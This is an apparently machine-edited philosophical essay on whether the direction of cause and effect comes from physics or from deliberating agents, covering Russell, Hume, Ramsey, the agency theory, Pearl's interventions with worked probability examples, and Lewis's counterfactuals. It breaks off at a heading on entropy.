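# Whether causal direction depends on the agent, and what that means for AI models of intervention

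## What is puzzling about the direction of cause and effect?

Causation has a direction. Acting on a cause changes its effect, but not the reverse, and this difference is called causal asymmetry. For example, heating a room raises the reading of the thermometer on the wall, but warming the thermometer in one's hand does not heat the room. Causes also come before their effects, at least in ordinary experience. *The Temporal Asymmetry of Causation* (Fernandes) gives the examples of a plane crash and a failed dinner party, whose causes all came earlier. Philosophers disagree about where the direction comes from. Some look for it in physics, others in the situation of agents, beings who deliberate and then act. The disagreement also matters in practice because engineers now build AI systems that must learn to predict the results of their own actions.

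Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, illustrate the puzzle with a lottery. Suppose a woman holds a ticket for a draw that took place yesterday, but the result has not been announced. Why does it seem absurd for her to do something now to make it more likely that her number was drawn? Her ignorance of the result can't be the reason, because she knows no more about tomorrow's draw, yet she can improve her chances in that one by buying another ticket or bribing whoever turns the barrel. Saying that yesterday's draw is over doesn't explain why she can't influence it. The fundamental laws of physics, where one would expect to find the reason, are surprisingly little help.

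### Laws that run both ways

Physicists and philosophers often call the fundamental laws time-symmetric, and they can mean two things by it, which Farr and Reutlinger (2013), in *A Relic of a Bygone Age?*, take care to separate. One is time-reversal invariance. Take any history that the laws allow, put its states in the opposite order, and reverse the velocities within each state; if the laws always allow the resulting history as well, they are time-reversal invariant. A film of frictionless billiard balls, shown backwards, still shows balls obeying Newton's laws. The other property is determination in both directions: given the complete state of a system at one moment, the laws fix its states at all other moments, earlier as well as later. (Where the laws are not deterministic, they fix probabilities instead.)

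A law can let the present determine both the past and the future without allowing histories to run in reverse. For example, a law might require some quantity to grow by exactly one unit every second. If the quantity is 2 now, it was 1 a second ago and will be 3 a second from now, so its present value determines both its past and its future. But the reversed history, in which the quantity shrinks, would break the law.

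Bertrand Russell began the modern debate with a 1912 essay that focused on determination. If a physicist knows the positions and velocities of a set of gravitating bodies at one instant, the equations give their positions at any other instant, before or after. In such a system, Russell wrote in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*, nothing can be called a cause or an effect, and "there is merely a formula." The future determines the past in exactly the same sense as the past determines the future, because "determine" means only that some variables are a function of others. From this and other arguments, Russell concluded in *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem* that physics had stopped looking for causes because there are none, and that the law of causality was "a relic of a bygone age".

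Fernandes illustrates a related difficulty with a table of twenty-six billiard balls. Ball A strikes ball B, which was at rest, and B rolls away. Anyone watching would say that A's motion caused B's. Newton's laws, however, connect the positions and velocities of all twenty-six balls at one time with those at another. They do not single out A's motion as the cause and B's as the effect, so somebody has to add that distinction.

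How good is the argument from symmetry? It fails if it rests on time-reversal invariance, and Farr and Reutlinger explain why. The reversed history contains different states from the original, with the velocities turned round, so its being possible does not show that, in the original, the later state produced the earlier one. A philosopher who believes that earlier states always produce later ones can accept both histories and hold that each unfolds forwards. Nor is it clear that reversing a history would simply exchange its causes and effects. *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal* (2022), as *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal* (2022) is titled, argues

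 that a time-reversed world may have no causal relations at all, because its histories are unstable under intervention: fragments that fly together into a wine glass would fail to do so if anyone nudged one of them.

Determination in both directions supports Russell's argument better, because it concerns a single pair of states, each of which determines the other. It also weakens one objection from particle physics. Experiments on particles called neutral K-mesons suggest that the fundamental laws are not perfectly time-reversal invariant. But a law can lack this invariance and still determine the past as fully as the future, as the example of the growing quantity shows.

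Even so, the symmetry of the laws does not by itself rule out causes. Russell also needs the premise that causal relations must appear in the fundamental laws if they exist at all. Fernandes rejects this premise, noting that daffodils and pain do not appear in those laws either, and that causation might likewise emerge only on a larger scale. This response seems right, and the way physicists reason favours it. Price and Weslake describe a photon that passes through one polarising filter and then another. Physicists find it natural that the photon's state between the filters depends on the setting of the first, but very odd that it might depend in the same way on the setting of the second. They assume a causal direction in a process whose basic laws supply none. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* likewise concludes that Russell's plan to do without causes proved infeasible, but that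 it left open the question of where the asymmetry comes from.

Russell considered the objection that people can alter the future but not the past. He answered that people can no more make the future different from what it will be than make the past different from what it was. He called it a tautology that present wishes affect only the future, because "effect" means something later than its cause. He also allowed that the past would have been different if our present wishes had been different, since those wishes depend on the past. He thought the remaining difference was mainly one of feeling, which arises because people remember the past and not the future.

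The lottery is a counterexample to Russell's view. The ticket holder has no memory of the result, so memory cannot be what makes her efforts pointless. Price and Weslake make the same point by asking whether people would be free to profit from yesterday's horse race if Russell were right.

### Hume's label

An earlier version of Russell's tautology appears in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), which defined a cause as an object "precedent and contiguous to another", where all objects like the first stand in the same relations to objects like the second. Contiguity (being next to each other) and the regular pairing of two kinds of event have no direction, so the asymmetry of causation can come only from "precedent". On this account, people just call the earlier of two suitably related events the cause and the later one the effect. Price and Weslake compare these labels to the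 word "royal", which is just a label for members of a ruling family, so it would be a mistake to search for an inner quality that makes them royal.

In *Of probability; and of the idea of cause and effect*, Hume argued that a cause must come before its effect. If any cause could be simultaneous with its effect, he reasoned, then all causes must be, since a cause that delayed even for a moment would need something else to set it going and so would not be the sole cause. Every chain of causes would then happen in a single instant, and no event would follow another. Whatever its merits, this argument counts only against simultaneous causes and does not rule out a cause that comes after its effect. Hume told readers who found it unsatisfactory that the matter was "of no great importance".

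It matters more than he supposed, and his account has two defects. The first is that it makes backward causation, in which a cause comes later than its effect, a contradiction in terms. But physicists have seriously considered theories that involve backward causation, and some solutions of Einstein's equations for gravity contain paths along which a traveller could arrive before setting out. Fernandes cites both as evidence that backward causation is at least coherent. Perhaps it never happens, but that is a question about the world, which a definition should not settle.

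Hume's definition has another, more serious defect. It does not explain why people act for the sake of later events and not earlier ones. Suppose someone tells the ticket holder that nothing she does now can cause yesterday's result, because causes, by definition, come first. She can reply that the word "cause" doesn't matter to her. If some act available to her now would guarantee that her ticket had won, she would perform it, whatever other people called the connection. The British philosopher Michael Dummett made this point in 1954, and Price and Weslake adopt it.

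A real convention is easy to reverse, as Sweden showed when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Fernandes observes that nobody could switch the direction of explanation and control in that way.

Price and Weslake draw a general requirement from this second defect, which they call the Practical Relevance Constraint. An account of why causation points from past to future should also explain why deliberation does, or at least explain the two together. This rules out both Hume's view and the view that causal direction is a basic feature of reality over and above anything in physics. If the second view were true, the world could have had exactly the same physics with its causal arrows reversed, and no observation could reveal which way they point. It would then be unclear why an agent who wants to win a lottery should care about their direction.

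Many philosophers say that a rational agent chooses an act for its effects. They therefore have to explain why effects, and not other things correlated with the act, should guide the choice. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor who has already acted on a forecast of one's choice, makes the question hard to ignore. These philosophers cannot reply that a theory of causation need not also be a theory of deliberation, although someone who thinks causation has no special bearing on choice could.

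### What data leave open

If neither the laws nor a definition provides the direction, perhaps observation does. Statisticians' basic tool for discovering causes is the causal graph, in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates it with a barometer. A fall in air pressure lowers the mercury and also brings on a storm, so the graph has one arrow from pressure to mercury and another from pressure to storm. No arrow connects mercury and storm, although falling mercury is a good sign of a storm. Air pressure is a confounder here. The confounders that matter most for agents are factors that influence both an action and its apparent result.

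The barometer also illustrates the difference between conditioning and intervention. Conditioning means updating one's beliefs after learning that a variable has a certain value, and is written P(y | x), the probability of y given x. Someone who sees the mercury fall should expect a storm. Intervention means setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(x). Someone who drains mercury from the tube should expect no change in the weather. On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into the variable and leaves the other relationships unchanged.

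*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives a small example that shows what these tools can determine. Measurements of two quantities, A and B, follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. Both have mean 0. A has variance 1 and B has variance 2, where variance measures how widely values spread around the mean. Their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is 1. These five numbers describe the distribution completely. If we assume for now that there is no confounder, does A cause B, or does B cause A?

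Start with A → B. Let A have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

B = A + E,

where E is random noise, independent of A, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then B has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and the covariance of A and B is just the variance of A, which is 1. The model fits the data exactly.

Now try B → A. Let B have mean 0 and variance 2, and let

A = B/2 + F,

where F is noise, independent of B, with mean 0 and variance 0.5. Then A has variance 2/4 + 0.5 = 1, and the covariance is half the variance of B, which is again 1. This model fits exactly too. No quantity of further measurements could favour one over the other, because the two models imply the same distribution down to the last decimal.

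They also give the same results for conditioning, because the calculation doesn't use the direction of the arrow. Suppose an observer learns that B = 5. For normal variables with mean 0, the expected value of A is then the covariance divided by the variance of B, times the observed value: (1/2) × 5 = 2.5. The variance of A falls to 1 − 1²/2 = 0.5.

The two models give different results under intervention. In the model A → B, the operation do(B = 5) deletes the arrow into B and replaces the equation B = A + E with B = 5, while A still has mean 0 and variance 1. In the model B → A, no arrow points into B, so there is nothing to delete and the equation for A still holds. A becomes 5/2 + F, with mean 2.5 and variance 0.5. Someone who wanted to raise A by raising B would therefore succeed only if B → A is the correct model.

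If we drop the assumption about confounders, a third model is possible. In this model, a hidden factor C, with mean 0 and variance 1, influences both quantities. A is 0.8C plus noise of variance 0.36, and B is 1.25C plus noise of variance 0.4375. The variances are again 1 and 2, and the covariance is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, but setting either quantity has no effect on the other.

| Model | A after observing B = 5 | A after do(B = 5) | B after do(A = 2) |
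|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | mean 2.5, variance 0.5 | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 2, variance 1 |
| B → A | mean 2.5, variance 0.5 | mean 2.5, variance 0.5 | mean 0, variance 2 |
| A ← C → B | mean 2.5, variance 0.5 | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 2 |

The data alone, then, do not fix the direction, though measuring more variables sometimes helps. Suppose X and Z are independent but become dependent once Y is known. If there are no hidden factors and, as is usually assumed, causal influences do not happen to cancel out exactly, then both arrows must point into Y. Other patterns remain ambiguous. The chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply the same independences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that probabilities can in general narrow the choice only to such a class of graphs.

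Two further sources of information would settle the causal direction between A and B. One is time. Pearl proved that, if there are no hidden common causes and some technical conditions hold, the probabilities determine a single graph once the time order of the variables is known. But the theorem assumes that only earlier variables can cause later ones, so, like Hume, it uses time order to label cause and effect. Scientists can reasonably make this assumption in their work, but it doesn't help explain why causes come before their effects.

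The other source is experiment. If we set B to 5 and look at A, then set A to 2 and look at B, we can use the table to tell which model is right. Tossing a coin to decide who receives the drug in a trial helps in a similar way, because the things that would normally influence the treatment no longer do. All this assumes that the experimenter can tell which real actions set B without changing A's own mechanism, and Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this is much less clear than it sounds. Still, it is striking that the surest way to find the direction of cause and effect is to act.

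### Two places to look for the arrow

Philosophers have made two main proposals about what that connection with action is. The first is that the direction of causation is a physical fact, though not one about the fundamental laws. Smoke spreads through a room but does not gather again, and many physicists trace such one-way processes to the past hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one). Price and Weslake use the term "third arrow" for any physical asymmetry that could link the direction of causation to the direction of time. This arrow would point from causes to effects, and agents would deliberate about the future because the same asymmetry shapes what they can do.

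The rival proposal, causal perspectivalism, holds that the difference between cause and effect reflects the standpoint of a deliberating agent. Similarly, a street has two sides, but which one is the left depends on the way one is facing. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, suggested in 1929 that the difference between cause and effect seems to arise from the situation of someone who is deliberating.

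## How could the difference between cause and effect come from the agent?

Ramsey came to this suggestion through a problem about laws of nature. In *General Propositions and Causality*, he treated a law as a rule for judging, by which someone who accepts that all Fs are Gs will regard any F they meet as a G. Such rules have no direction in time. They can lead from fire to smoke or from smoke back to fire, so they don't explain why people say that the smoke exists because of the fire and never the reverse. Ramsey considered Hume's solution, which was to settle the matter by definition, but felt that it was wrong.

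Ramsey looked at what a person can treat as evidence while deliberating. In a passage that *Causation, Projection, Inference, and Agency* (Beebee, 2015) quotes, he wrote that any choice open to us now is, for us, irrelevant to past events. Other people, or we ourselves later, may treat the choice as a sign of the past, but "to us now what we do affects only ...". In his view, then, to say that I cannot affect the past is to say something about my degrees of belief.

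Beebee illustrates the idea with a bet on a horse that ran yesterday. The gambler has not seen the result and gives the horse a 25 per cent chance of having won. He can tear up his betting slip, wish hard, or book a holiday that he could afford only with the winnings, but the figure stays at 25 per cent. Learning that the horse won would change it, but he can choose only whether to look up the result, not what the result is.

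Onlookers, unlike someone deciding whether to act, can treat the action as a clue to its causes. Beebee imagines hearing her partner's key in the door and wondering whether he has had a bad day at the office. If she then hears him open a bottle of wine, a bad day becomes more likely. Her partner could reason the same way about himself by waiting to see whether he goes for the bottle. But he would then be predicting his own action, which Ramsey remarked a person can do only by standing apart from his future self. Once her partner asks himself whether to open the wine, opening it no longer gives him evidence about his day.

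This would be a weak foundation for causal asymmetry if it only described how people happen to think. Beebee points out that Ramsey also needs a reason why people ought to think this way, and she finds one in a later paper by Dummett. Suppose the ticket holder from the lottery believes that wearing her red hat tonight is correlated with having won yesterday. She also believes that she is free to wear the hat or not, and that she can find out the result first by reading the newspaper. These three beliefs conflict. If she reads that she lost and then puts on the hat, the correlation fails. If something stops her from putting it on, she was not free. People normally assume that they could learn about a past event without first knowing what they intend to do now, so they have to give up the correlation. They can't assume this about many future events. Ramsey himself had distinguished the past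 as what we can know about without knowing our present intentions.

### From effective means to causes

Peter Menzies and Huw Price turned Ramsey's remark into a theory of causation in 1993. By their definition, an event A causes a distinct event B if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. They credited the basic idea to R. G. Collingwood, Douglas Gasking and G. H. von Wright, and more tentatively to Ramsey, as Price recalls in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014).

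An effective means must make its end more probable, but ordinary conditional probability is the wrong measure, as the example of the falling barometer showed. Menzies and Price instead used agent probability, the probability of an outcome given that an act is freely chosen, so that the act is no longer evidence of its usual causes. Price illustrates the difference with an example that Beebee retells. Coco knows that a certain bodily state causes both migraines and a craving for chocolate. He likes chocolate but dreads migraines, and he has to decide whether to avoid chocolate.

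Suppose that over 1,000 evenings Coco is in the bodily state on 200, and eats chocolate on 160 of those. He also eats it on 160 of the other 800. A migraine follows on 90 per cent of the evenings with the state and 5 per cent of those without it, and the chocolate itself makes no difference. Half of his 320 chocolate evenings are then evenings with the state, so

P(migraine | chocolate) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475.

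Coco is in the state on only 40 of the 680 evenings without chocolate. He has 36 + 32 = 68 migraines on those 680 evenings, a rate of 10 per cent. For someone who only observes Coco, his eating chocolate is therefore evidence that a migraine is more likely.

For the agent probability, we suppose that Coco eats the chocolate as a free choice. The act then carries no information about his bodily state, which keeps its overall probability of 20 per cent, and the probability of a migraine is

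0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22.

The calculation for abstaining is the same, so avoiding chocolate is not a means of avoiding a migraine. A spoiled dinner, by contrast, can be a real effect of eating chocolate. Suppose chocolate spoils his dinner on 70 per cent of the evenings when he eats it, he has no appetite on 10 per cent of the others, and the bodily state affects neither figure.

| Outcome | Act | Ordinary conditional probability | Agent probability |
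|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine | eats chocolate | 47.5% | 22% |
| Migraine | abstains | 10% | 22% |
| Spoiled dinner | eats chocolate | 70% | 70% |
| Spoiled dinner | abstains | 10% | 10% |

The same test gives causation a direction. Freely heating the room makes a high thermometer reading more probable, but freely warming the thermometer does not change the probability that the room is warm.

In these examples, agent probability equals Pearl's P(y | do(x)). But Pearl's calculation takes the direction of the graph's arrows as given. Menzies and Price are trying to explain how the arrows get their direction, so they can't assume it. They need another reason to treat Coco's choice as uninformative about his bodily state.

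Price's answer depends on whom Coco should compare himself with. The figure of 47.5 per cent comes from all his chocolate evenings, including those on which he simply gave in to the craving. Tonight he is deciding by thinking about the correlation. As Beebee reconstructs the argument, the relevant statistics are those for people who decide in that way, and such people would reason identically whether or not they were in the state. Among them, chocolate and migraine should be uncorrelated. This is a good answer as long as the craving does not also bias the reasoning. Whether it does is an empirical question, and it may sometimes do so.

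### Beliefs of the form "either I do not do A, or O occurs"

Price and Weslake show that a version of the asymmetry appears even in beliefs that mention neither causes nor probabilities. A woman with her finger on a light switch believes that either she will not press it or the light will come on. An "either … or" sentence is true whenever at least one half is true, so this one can be true without the press causing anything. How she arrives at the belief matters. She hasn't already concluded that either half is true, but if she learned that one was false, she would infer the other.

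People have countless beliefs of the form "either I do not do A, or O occurs" when O comes after the act, but such beliefs are rare, and perhaps unknown in ordinary life, when O comes before it. For example, nobody thinks that either she will leave her red hat at home tonight or her number came up yesterday. This difference is a fact about what people believe about the actual world, so neither a definition of "cause" nor a rule about what would have happened if things had been different can explain it.

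Price and Weslake reject one possible explanation of the asymmetry, that small present differences go with large differences in the future but not in the past. This idea is close to the statistical-mechanical accounts that derive causal direction from the past hypothesis. In Price and Weslake's invented counterexample, a beachcomber finds a silver medallion in the sand. She may well believe that either it lacks the tiny inscription "CG 1753" or this beach is the long-lost resting place of the eighteenth-century Captain Greybeard. Here, as in detective work, a small present difference goes with a large difference in the past.

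The beachcomber could engrave the inscription herself. But she could learn nothing about Greybeard from letters she had just engraved, and she would no longer accept the "either … or" belief if its first half were up to her. So the asymmetry appears only when the agent regards one half as something to decide. Price and Weslake explain this by the timing of deliberation. An agent who thinks of an event as something she may decide to bring about places her own deliberation immediately before it. This replaces the history that such events usually have, and so breaks the usual inferences to the past. The usual inferences to the future still hold, since the new letters will show up in photographs and wear away with handling much as old ones would.

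This explanation allows for exceptions, which is an advantage if we don't want to rule out backward causation by definition. Price and Weslake adapt an old story about a traveller in Aleppo who is certain that Death will meet her at noon, wherever she is. She has a boarding pass for Damascus, but Death travels by road, so he must already be on his way. She believes that either she will stay in Aleppo or Death is already heading to Damascus, and she regards whether she stays as her own decision. If she can't find out which road he has taken before she decides, it seems reasonable for her to think that she has some influence over where he has been heading all morning.

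The medallion example does not show that deliberating removes every evidential link between an act and the past. Freshly engraved letters are excellent evidence that the engraver had a sharp tool and had been thinking about using it. Why, then, doesn't her engraving count as bringing it about that she had a tool a minute ago? The natural reply is that she already knew she had one, so there was nothing to achieve.

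### Deciding for the sake of something

In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes builds this reply into a condition on causation itself. She proposes that A is a cause of B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in what she calls proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. Deliberation is proper when the agent's deciding on an option is good evidence that the option will come about, and the agent's other evidence leaves open both which option she will decide on and whether the end she is deciding for obtains. Fernandes derives these conditions from the purpose of deliberation, which is to settle what one will do so that one can make further plans. Deliberation can't serve that purpose if the evidence has already settled the question.

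Fernandes's main example is Tamsin, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella to stay dry. Her decision to take it is good evidence that she will stay dry, so taking the umbrella counts as a cause of staying dry. But suppose Tamsin has a firm habit of taking it whenever she sees rain. Her decision is then also good evidence of rain, yet taking an umbrella doesn't cause rain. Fernandes replies that if Tamsin has seen the rain, her evidence already settles whether it is raining, so she cannot properly deliberate about taking the umbrella for the sake of rain. If she hasn't looked outside and has no other information about the weather, her decision has no connection with the rain, and the two would coincide only by luck.

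In the second situation, the decision isn't evidence of rain for anyone else either. Tamsin's housemate Tod might normally judge the weather by what she carries, but Fernandes says he would do well to ignore a decision she reached through proper deliberation. Fernandes differs here from Ramsey, who thought that an act could be evidence of the past for other people but not for the person choosing it. This difference is also why she regards causal relations as objective, although she explains them by their use to agents. In *Causal Perspectivalism*, by contrast, Price (2005) argues that causal concepts depend on the situation of whoever uses them, so creatures in other circumstances, such as agents reversed in time, would apply them differently.

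The argument about Tamsin works because her habit operates through something she sees. To generalise it, Fernandes has to assume that any reliable link between a decision and the past passes through some state of the agent, such as a perception, belief or desire, and that this state is part of her evidence while she deliberates. If a hidden influence affected decisions without appearing in any of these states, even a proper decision would be evidence about the past. Fernandes replies that an agent's own states can be part of her evidence even if she does not notice them or see what they indicate. This is a demanding notion of evidence, and she acknowledges that a standard strict enough to exclude every link to the past might make all deliberation improper. She answers that people's beliefs and desires rarely settle what they will decide, because people can reflect on those states and take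 them into account.

Both Fernandes and Price rely on the fact that deliberation comes before decision. Fernandes objects that Price assumed this without explaining it, and explains it by an asymmetry of memory. People can't deliberate about a decision while they are certain what it is. They remember their past decisions, so they can't deliberate about them afterwards, but they have nothing like memories of their future decisions. They do know some things about their own future. Tamsin may be sure that she will leave the apartment in two minutes, but she knows this through her present intentions and habits. Her memory of walking through the hall a minute ago doesn't depend on what she now intends.

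It seems that a person could deliberate now about a past decision she has forgotten, since she doesn't know how it went. Fernandes allows this, but denies that the new deliberation would be evidence about the old decision. It would be evidence only if the old decision settled how the later deliberation goes, regardless of what happens in between. The old decision would then be a record of the future, and there seem to be no such records.

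Fernandes borrows a physical explanation of why there are records of the past and none of the future from the philosopher David Albert. A record is a present state of a small part of the world, such as a footprint or a memory, that is reliable evidence of another time even if one doesn't know what happened in between. Albert argues that the past hypothesis makes records of the past possible, and that there are no records of the future because no similar assumption constrains the end of the universe. Fernandes's explanation therefore starts with the low entropy of the early universe, which explains why we have records, including memories, of the past. Memory then explains why deliberation comes before decision, and that order explains the direction of causation.

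Her preferred account of evidence draws on the same physics. If the gas in a box is partly spread out, the laws of motion, together with the usual probabilities for how the molecules are arranged, make it very likely that the gas will be more spread out later. The same calculation run backwards wrongly implies that the gas was also more spread out earlier. We can correctly infer that it started in a cluster only if we add the assumption that the box began in a low-entropy state. Fernandes suggests that the probabilities behind everyday evidence, such as the chance that a bottle will break when Suzy decides to throw a rock at it, come from physics in this way.

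Entropy may explain much of the difference between cause and effect and still leave a role for the agent. Fernandes (2016) argues in *A Deliberative Account of Causation* that statistical-mechanical accounts pick out certain relations as causal without showing why anyone should care about them, and that deliberation supplies the reason. Price and Weslake concede less to physics. They say the past hypothesis may help explain why there are creatures who deliberate before they act, but it may equally help explain why there are creatures who tell left from right, and nobody concludes that "left" means something about the early universe. The comparison is fair for the meaning of "cause" but less convincing for the direction of causation, because people can swap left and right by turning round, while nobody has ever swapped past and future.

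### Is agency already a causal notion?

Defining causes as things by which agents could bring about other things looks circular, because to bring something about is to cause it. Menzies and Price answered with a comparison to colour. On one familiar view, red things are those that look red to people with normal sight in normal conditions. A child can learn what looking red is without already having the concept of redness, because an adult can point to some tomatoes. Similarly, everyone has achieved one thing by doing another since early childhood, and can learn the idea of bringing something about from these cases before having any general idea of causation.

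James Woodward, a philosopher who defines causes in terms of interventions, objected that this makes causal concepts depend too much on conscious experience, even though much causal learning consists of acquiring skills and habits. Price replied that he and Menzies meant "experience" as job advertisements use the word. A school that asks for teaching experience wants people who have taught, not people who have only watched others teach.

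On the main question, though, Price has since changed his position. He now grants that "agents" is a poor answer to the question of what a world must contain for there to be causes in it, like saying that bricks are made from a special kind of brick. He no longer offers a definition of causation, and instead pursues what he calls philosophical anthropology, which tries to explain how creatures like us came to think and talk in causal terms. The explanation requires our ancestors to have been agents, but not to have thought of themselves as agents, and a modern theorist can describe what they did in causal language without circularity. This answers the objection, but it has the major drawback of not explaining what causation is.

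Price and Weslake, like Fernandes, can reply without conceding as much, by describing deliberation without causal terms. The "either … or" beliefs contain none, and Fernandes's three conditions are stated only in terms of evidence. She criticises Price's earlier work for relying on a causal notion, because it had the agent assume that her act has a causal history independent of everything but her own deliberation. Evidence may itself be a causal notion. Fernandes answers that even if it is, people understand what it means for one thing to be a good reason to believe another, and that this understanding is enough to make her condition informative. That seems right for Tamsin and her umbrella.

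A case of Woodward's that Price discusses is less clear. An experimenter freely gives patients a drug that has no effect on their illness, and they recover because receiving treatment encourages them. Her decision to give the drug is good evidence that they will recover, so taking the drug seems to count as a cause of recovery under both Fernandes's condition and Menzies and Price's. The obvious repair is to require that the act not influence recovery by any route that bypasses the drug, but this requirement is itself causal. Woodward builds such requirements into his definition of an intervention and accepts the circle. A defender of the agency theory could instead have the experimenter choose between the drug and an identical-looking dummy pill, since that choice would make no difference to recovery. But it is hard to see how she could know that this is the right comparison without some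 prior idea of how pills and encouragement work.

### Causes that nobody could manipulate

Van Aken (2018), in *Causal Interactionism*, uses the extinction of the dinosaurs to show why many readers will think the agency theory obviously false. An asteroid struck the Earth about 65 million years ago and the dinosaurs died out, but no agent was there and none could have moved the asteroid. Earthquakes and the insides of stars raise the same difficulty.

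Sunsets were already red before animals evolved eyes, by the standard of redness people use now. Menzies and Price held that people can likewise apply their present standard of causation to a world without agents. It is harder to say how that standard applies to things far too big or too remote to manipulate, such as continental plates. Menzies and Price appealed to resemblance. On their account, when an agent can produce one event by means of another, this is due to certain noncausal features of the situation. If a pair of events beyond anyone's control, such as a movement of the plates and an earthquake, has the same features, people infer that it is a case of causation too. Price recounts that he and Menzies were wary of saying instead that the plates' movement causes earthquakes because an agent able to move the plates would thereby produce earthquakes, partly because adding such an agent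 might change the situation.

Woodward doubts that any non-causal resemblance is enough. A seismologist's model may look very much like a fault in the Earth's crust and still behave differently, because processes that are negligible on a laboratory bench become important over hundreds of kilometres. He argues that the model and the fault must share the same causal processes, so the definition of causation still contains a causal term.

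Price responds that Woodward has the same problem. Woodward also believes that there are causes inside the sun and in distant galaxies, where nobody will ever intervene, and he too must infer this from cases where people can. The agency theorist can use whatever principle Woodward uses for this inference. The principle can be expected to mislead sometimes, as with a model that fails at full scale. But Woodward never tried to define causation in non-causal terms, so he can say that the sun and the laboratory share causal processes. Menzies and Price could not say this in 1993, because they were attempting such a definition. Price's reply therefore defends his current theory better than the one Woodward attacked.

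Fernandes gives a more detailed procedure. Suppose a flying rock breaks a bottle when nobody is near. We can imagine adding a person, Suzy, who throws the rock, because her presence would not change how the rock and bottle behave once the rock is in the air. We can then ask whether her decision to throw would be evidence that the bottle breaks. Sometimes we have to remove something instead, as when billiard balls lie under unbreakable glass. We can imagine the balls without the glass and ask what a player's decisions would be evidence for.

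No such adjustment will work for the early universe, where a person would disturb everything. For these cases Fernandes introduces a hypothetical agent whose decision on a state is stipulated to settle whether it obtains, and who has no other physical effect. Suppose an early event left the universe with more matter than antimatter, and nothing before the event determined whether it would happen. If the event's happening is good evidence that matter would predominate, then the agent's decision that it happen is also good evidence, and the event counts as a cause.

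The most difficult cases are those in which earlier conditions did settle the event. Fernandes then has to break the evidential link between the event and what came before it, while keeping its links to what came after. She admits that this looks somewhat artificial. The choice of which side to break also gives causation its direction, and nothing in the event itself requires the break to be on the earlier side. Fernandes puts it there because real agents are cut off from their past in this way but not from their future, and she projects this feature onto the imaginary agent. She accepts that in a very simple world, without the asymmetries that make agents what they are, there may be no reason to project in one direction rather than the other, and that if causes there still seemed to us to come first, that would be only a habit of ours.

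## Can physics supply the direction without an agent?

Fernandes's explanation starts from the low entropy of the early universe but gets to causation only through memory and deliberation. A bolder view is that some physical asymmetry puts causes before effects whether or not anyone is there to act, and that agents deliberate about the future because that is where the effects are. The philosopher David Lewis made the best-known attempt at such an explanation, starting from the traces that events leave behind.

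### Miracles and traces

Lewis analysed causation using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Roughly, Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break because the bottle would have stayed whole if she had not thrown the rock. If the present were different, the future would be different too, but the past hardly ever would be. On Lewis's theory, this is why causes come before their effects. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), he argued that fixing the past by rule whenever we imagine a change in the present was too rigid, because it would make time travel and backward causation impossible by definition. He wanted a rule that treats both directions of time alike, so that the direction of causation depends on the facts about our world.

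To work out what would have happened if President Nixon had pressed a working nuclear button, Lewis looks for the imaginary world most similar to ours in which Nixon presses it. He assumes deterministic laws, so a world that obeys our laws and differs from ours at any time must differ from it at all times. A world that shares our past can therefore include the button press only if something in it breaks our laws, which Lewis calls a miracle. A small miracle, such as a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain, is enough to make him press the button, and the missiles then launch.

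Keeping our future the same is much harder. Another small miracle could stop the signal in the wire, but Nixon's fingerprint would still be on the button and the click would still be on his tape recorder. The wire would be slightly warm, and light carrying an image of his hand would be travelling into space. Returning history exactly to its actual course would take a separate miracle for each of these traces. Lewis gives most weight to avoiding large, varied miracles, then to maximising the region that matches our world perfectly, and less to avoiding small miracles. He does not refer to past or future in this ranking. The world with our past and a nuclear war still ranks as closer to ours, because a small miracle is enough to depart from our history but rejoining it would take a large, varied one.

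Lewis explained the difference in size by what he called the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event leaves many separate traces, and he thought that, given the laws of nature, many different combinations of them would each be enough to determine that it had happened. Earlier conditions rarely determine an event in so many separate ways. He accepted that a world containing a single atom would lack this asymmetry.

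Elga's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* shows that rejoining our history can take as small a change as leaving it. In the paper's example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. Played backwards, vibrations in the pan and the air converge on the egg and throw it up into its shell, which requires exact coordination among a huge number of molecules. If we shift a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and work out what must have come before, the shifted molecules knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the vibrations never converge. So as we go back in time, the egg stays in the pan, cools, and eventually rots.

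Told forward in time, this history begins with a puddle of rotten slime, which becomes fresher, warms up, and by 8:05 looks like a freshly fried egg. Gretta remembers cracking the egg, and a neighbour's videotape shows her doing so, but she never did. Only one small miracle separates this world from ours, and the two match perfectly from 8:05 onwards. So no number of traces can guarantee that an event happened, because all of them could be misleading at once.

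This seems decisive against Lewis's claim about traces. Jeffrey Dunn defends Lewis by arguing that the ranking of worlds should also take account of the laws of the special sciences, including the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. An egg that un-rots would be a large violation of that law. The repair deals with Elga's case, but it relies on entropy where Lewis relied on traces, and we need to know why entropy increases in only one direction. Lewis ended his paper by regretting that he could not connect his asymmetries with that of entropy.

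### Entropy and the past hypothesis

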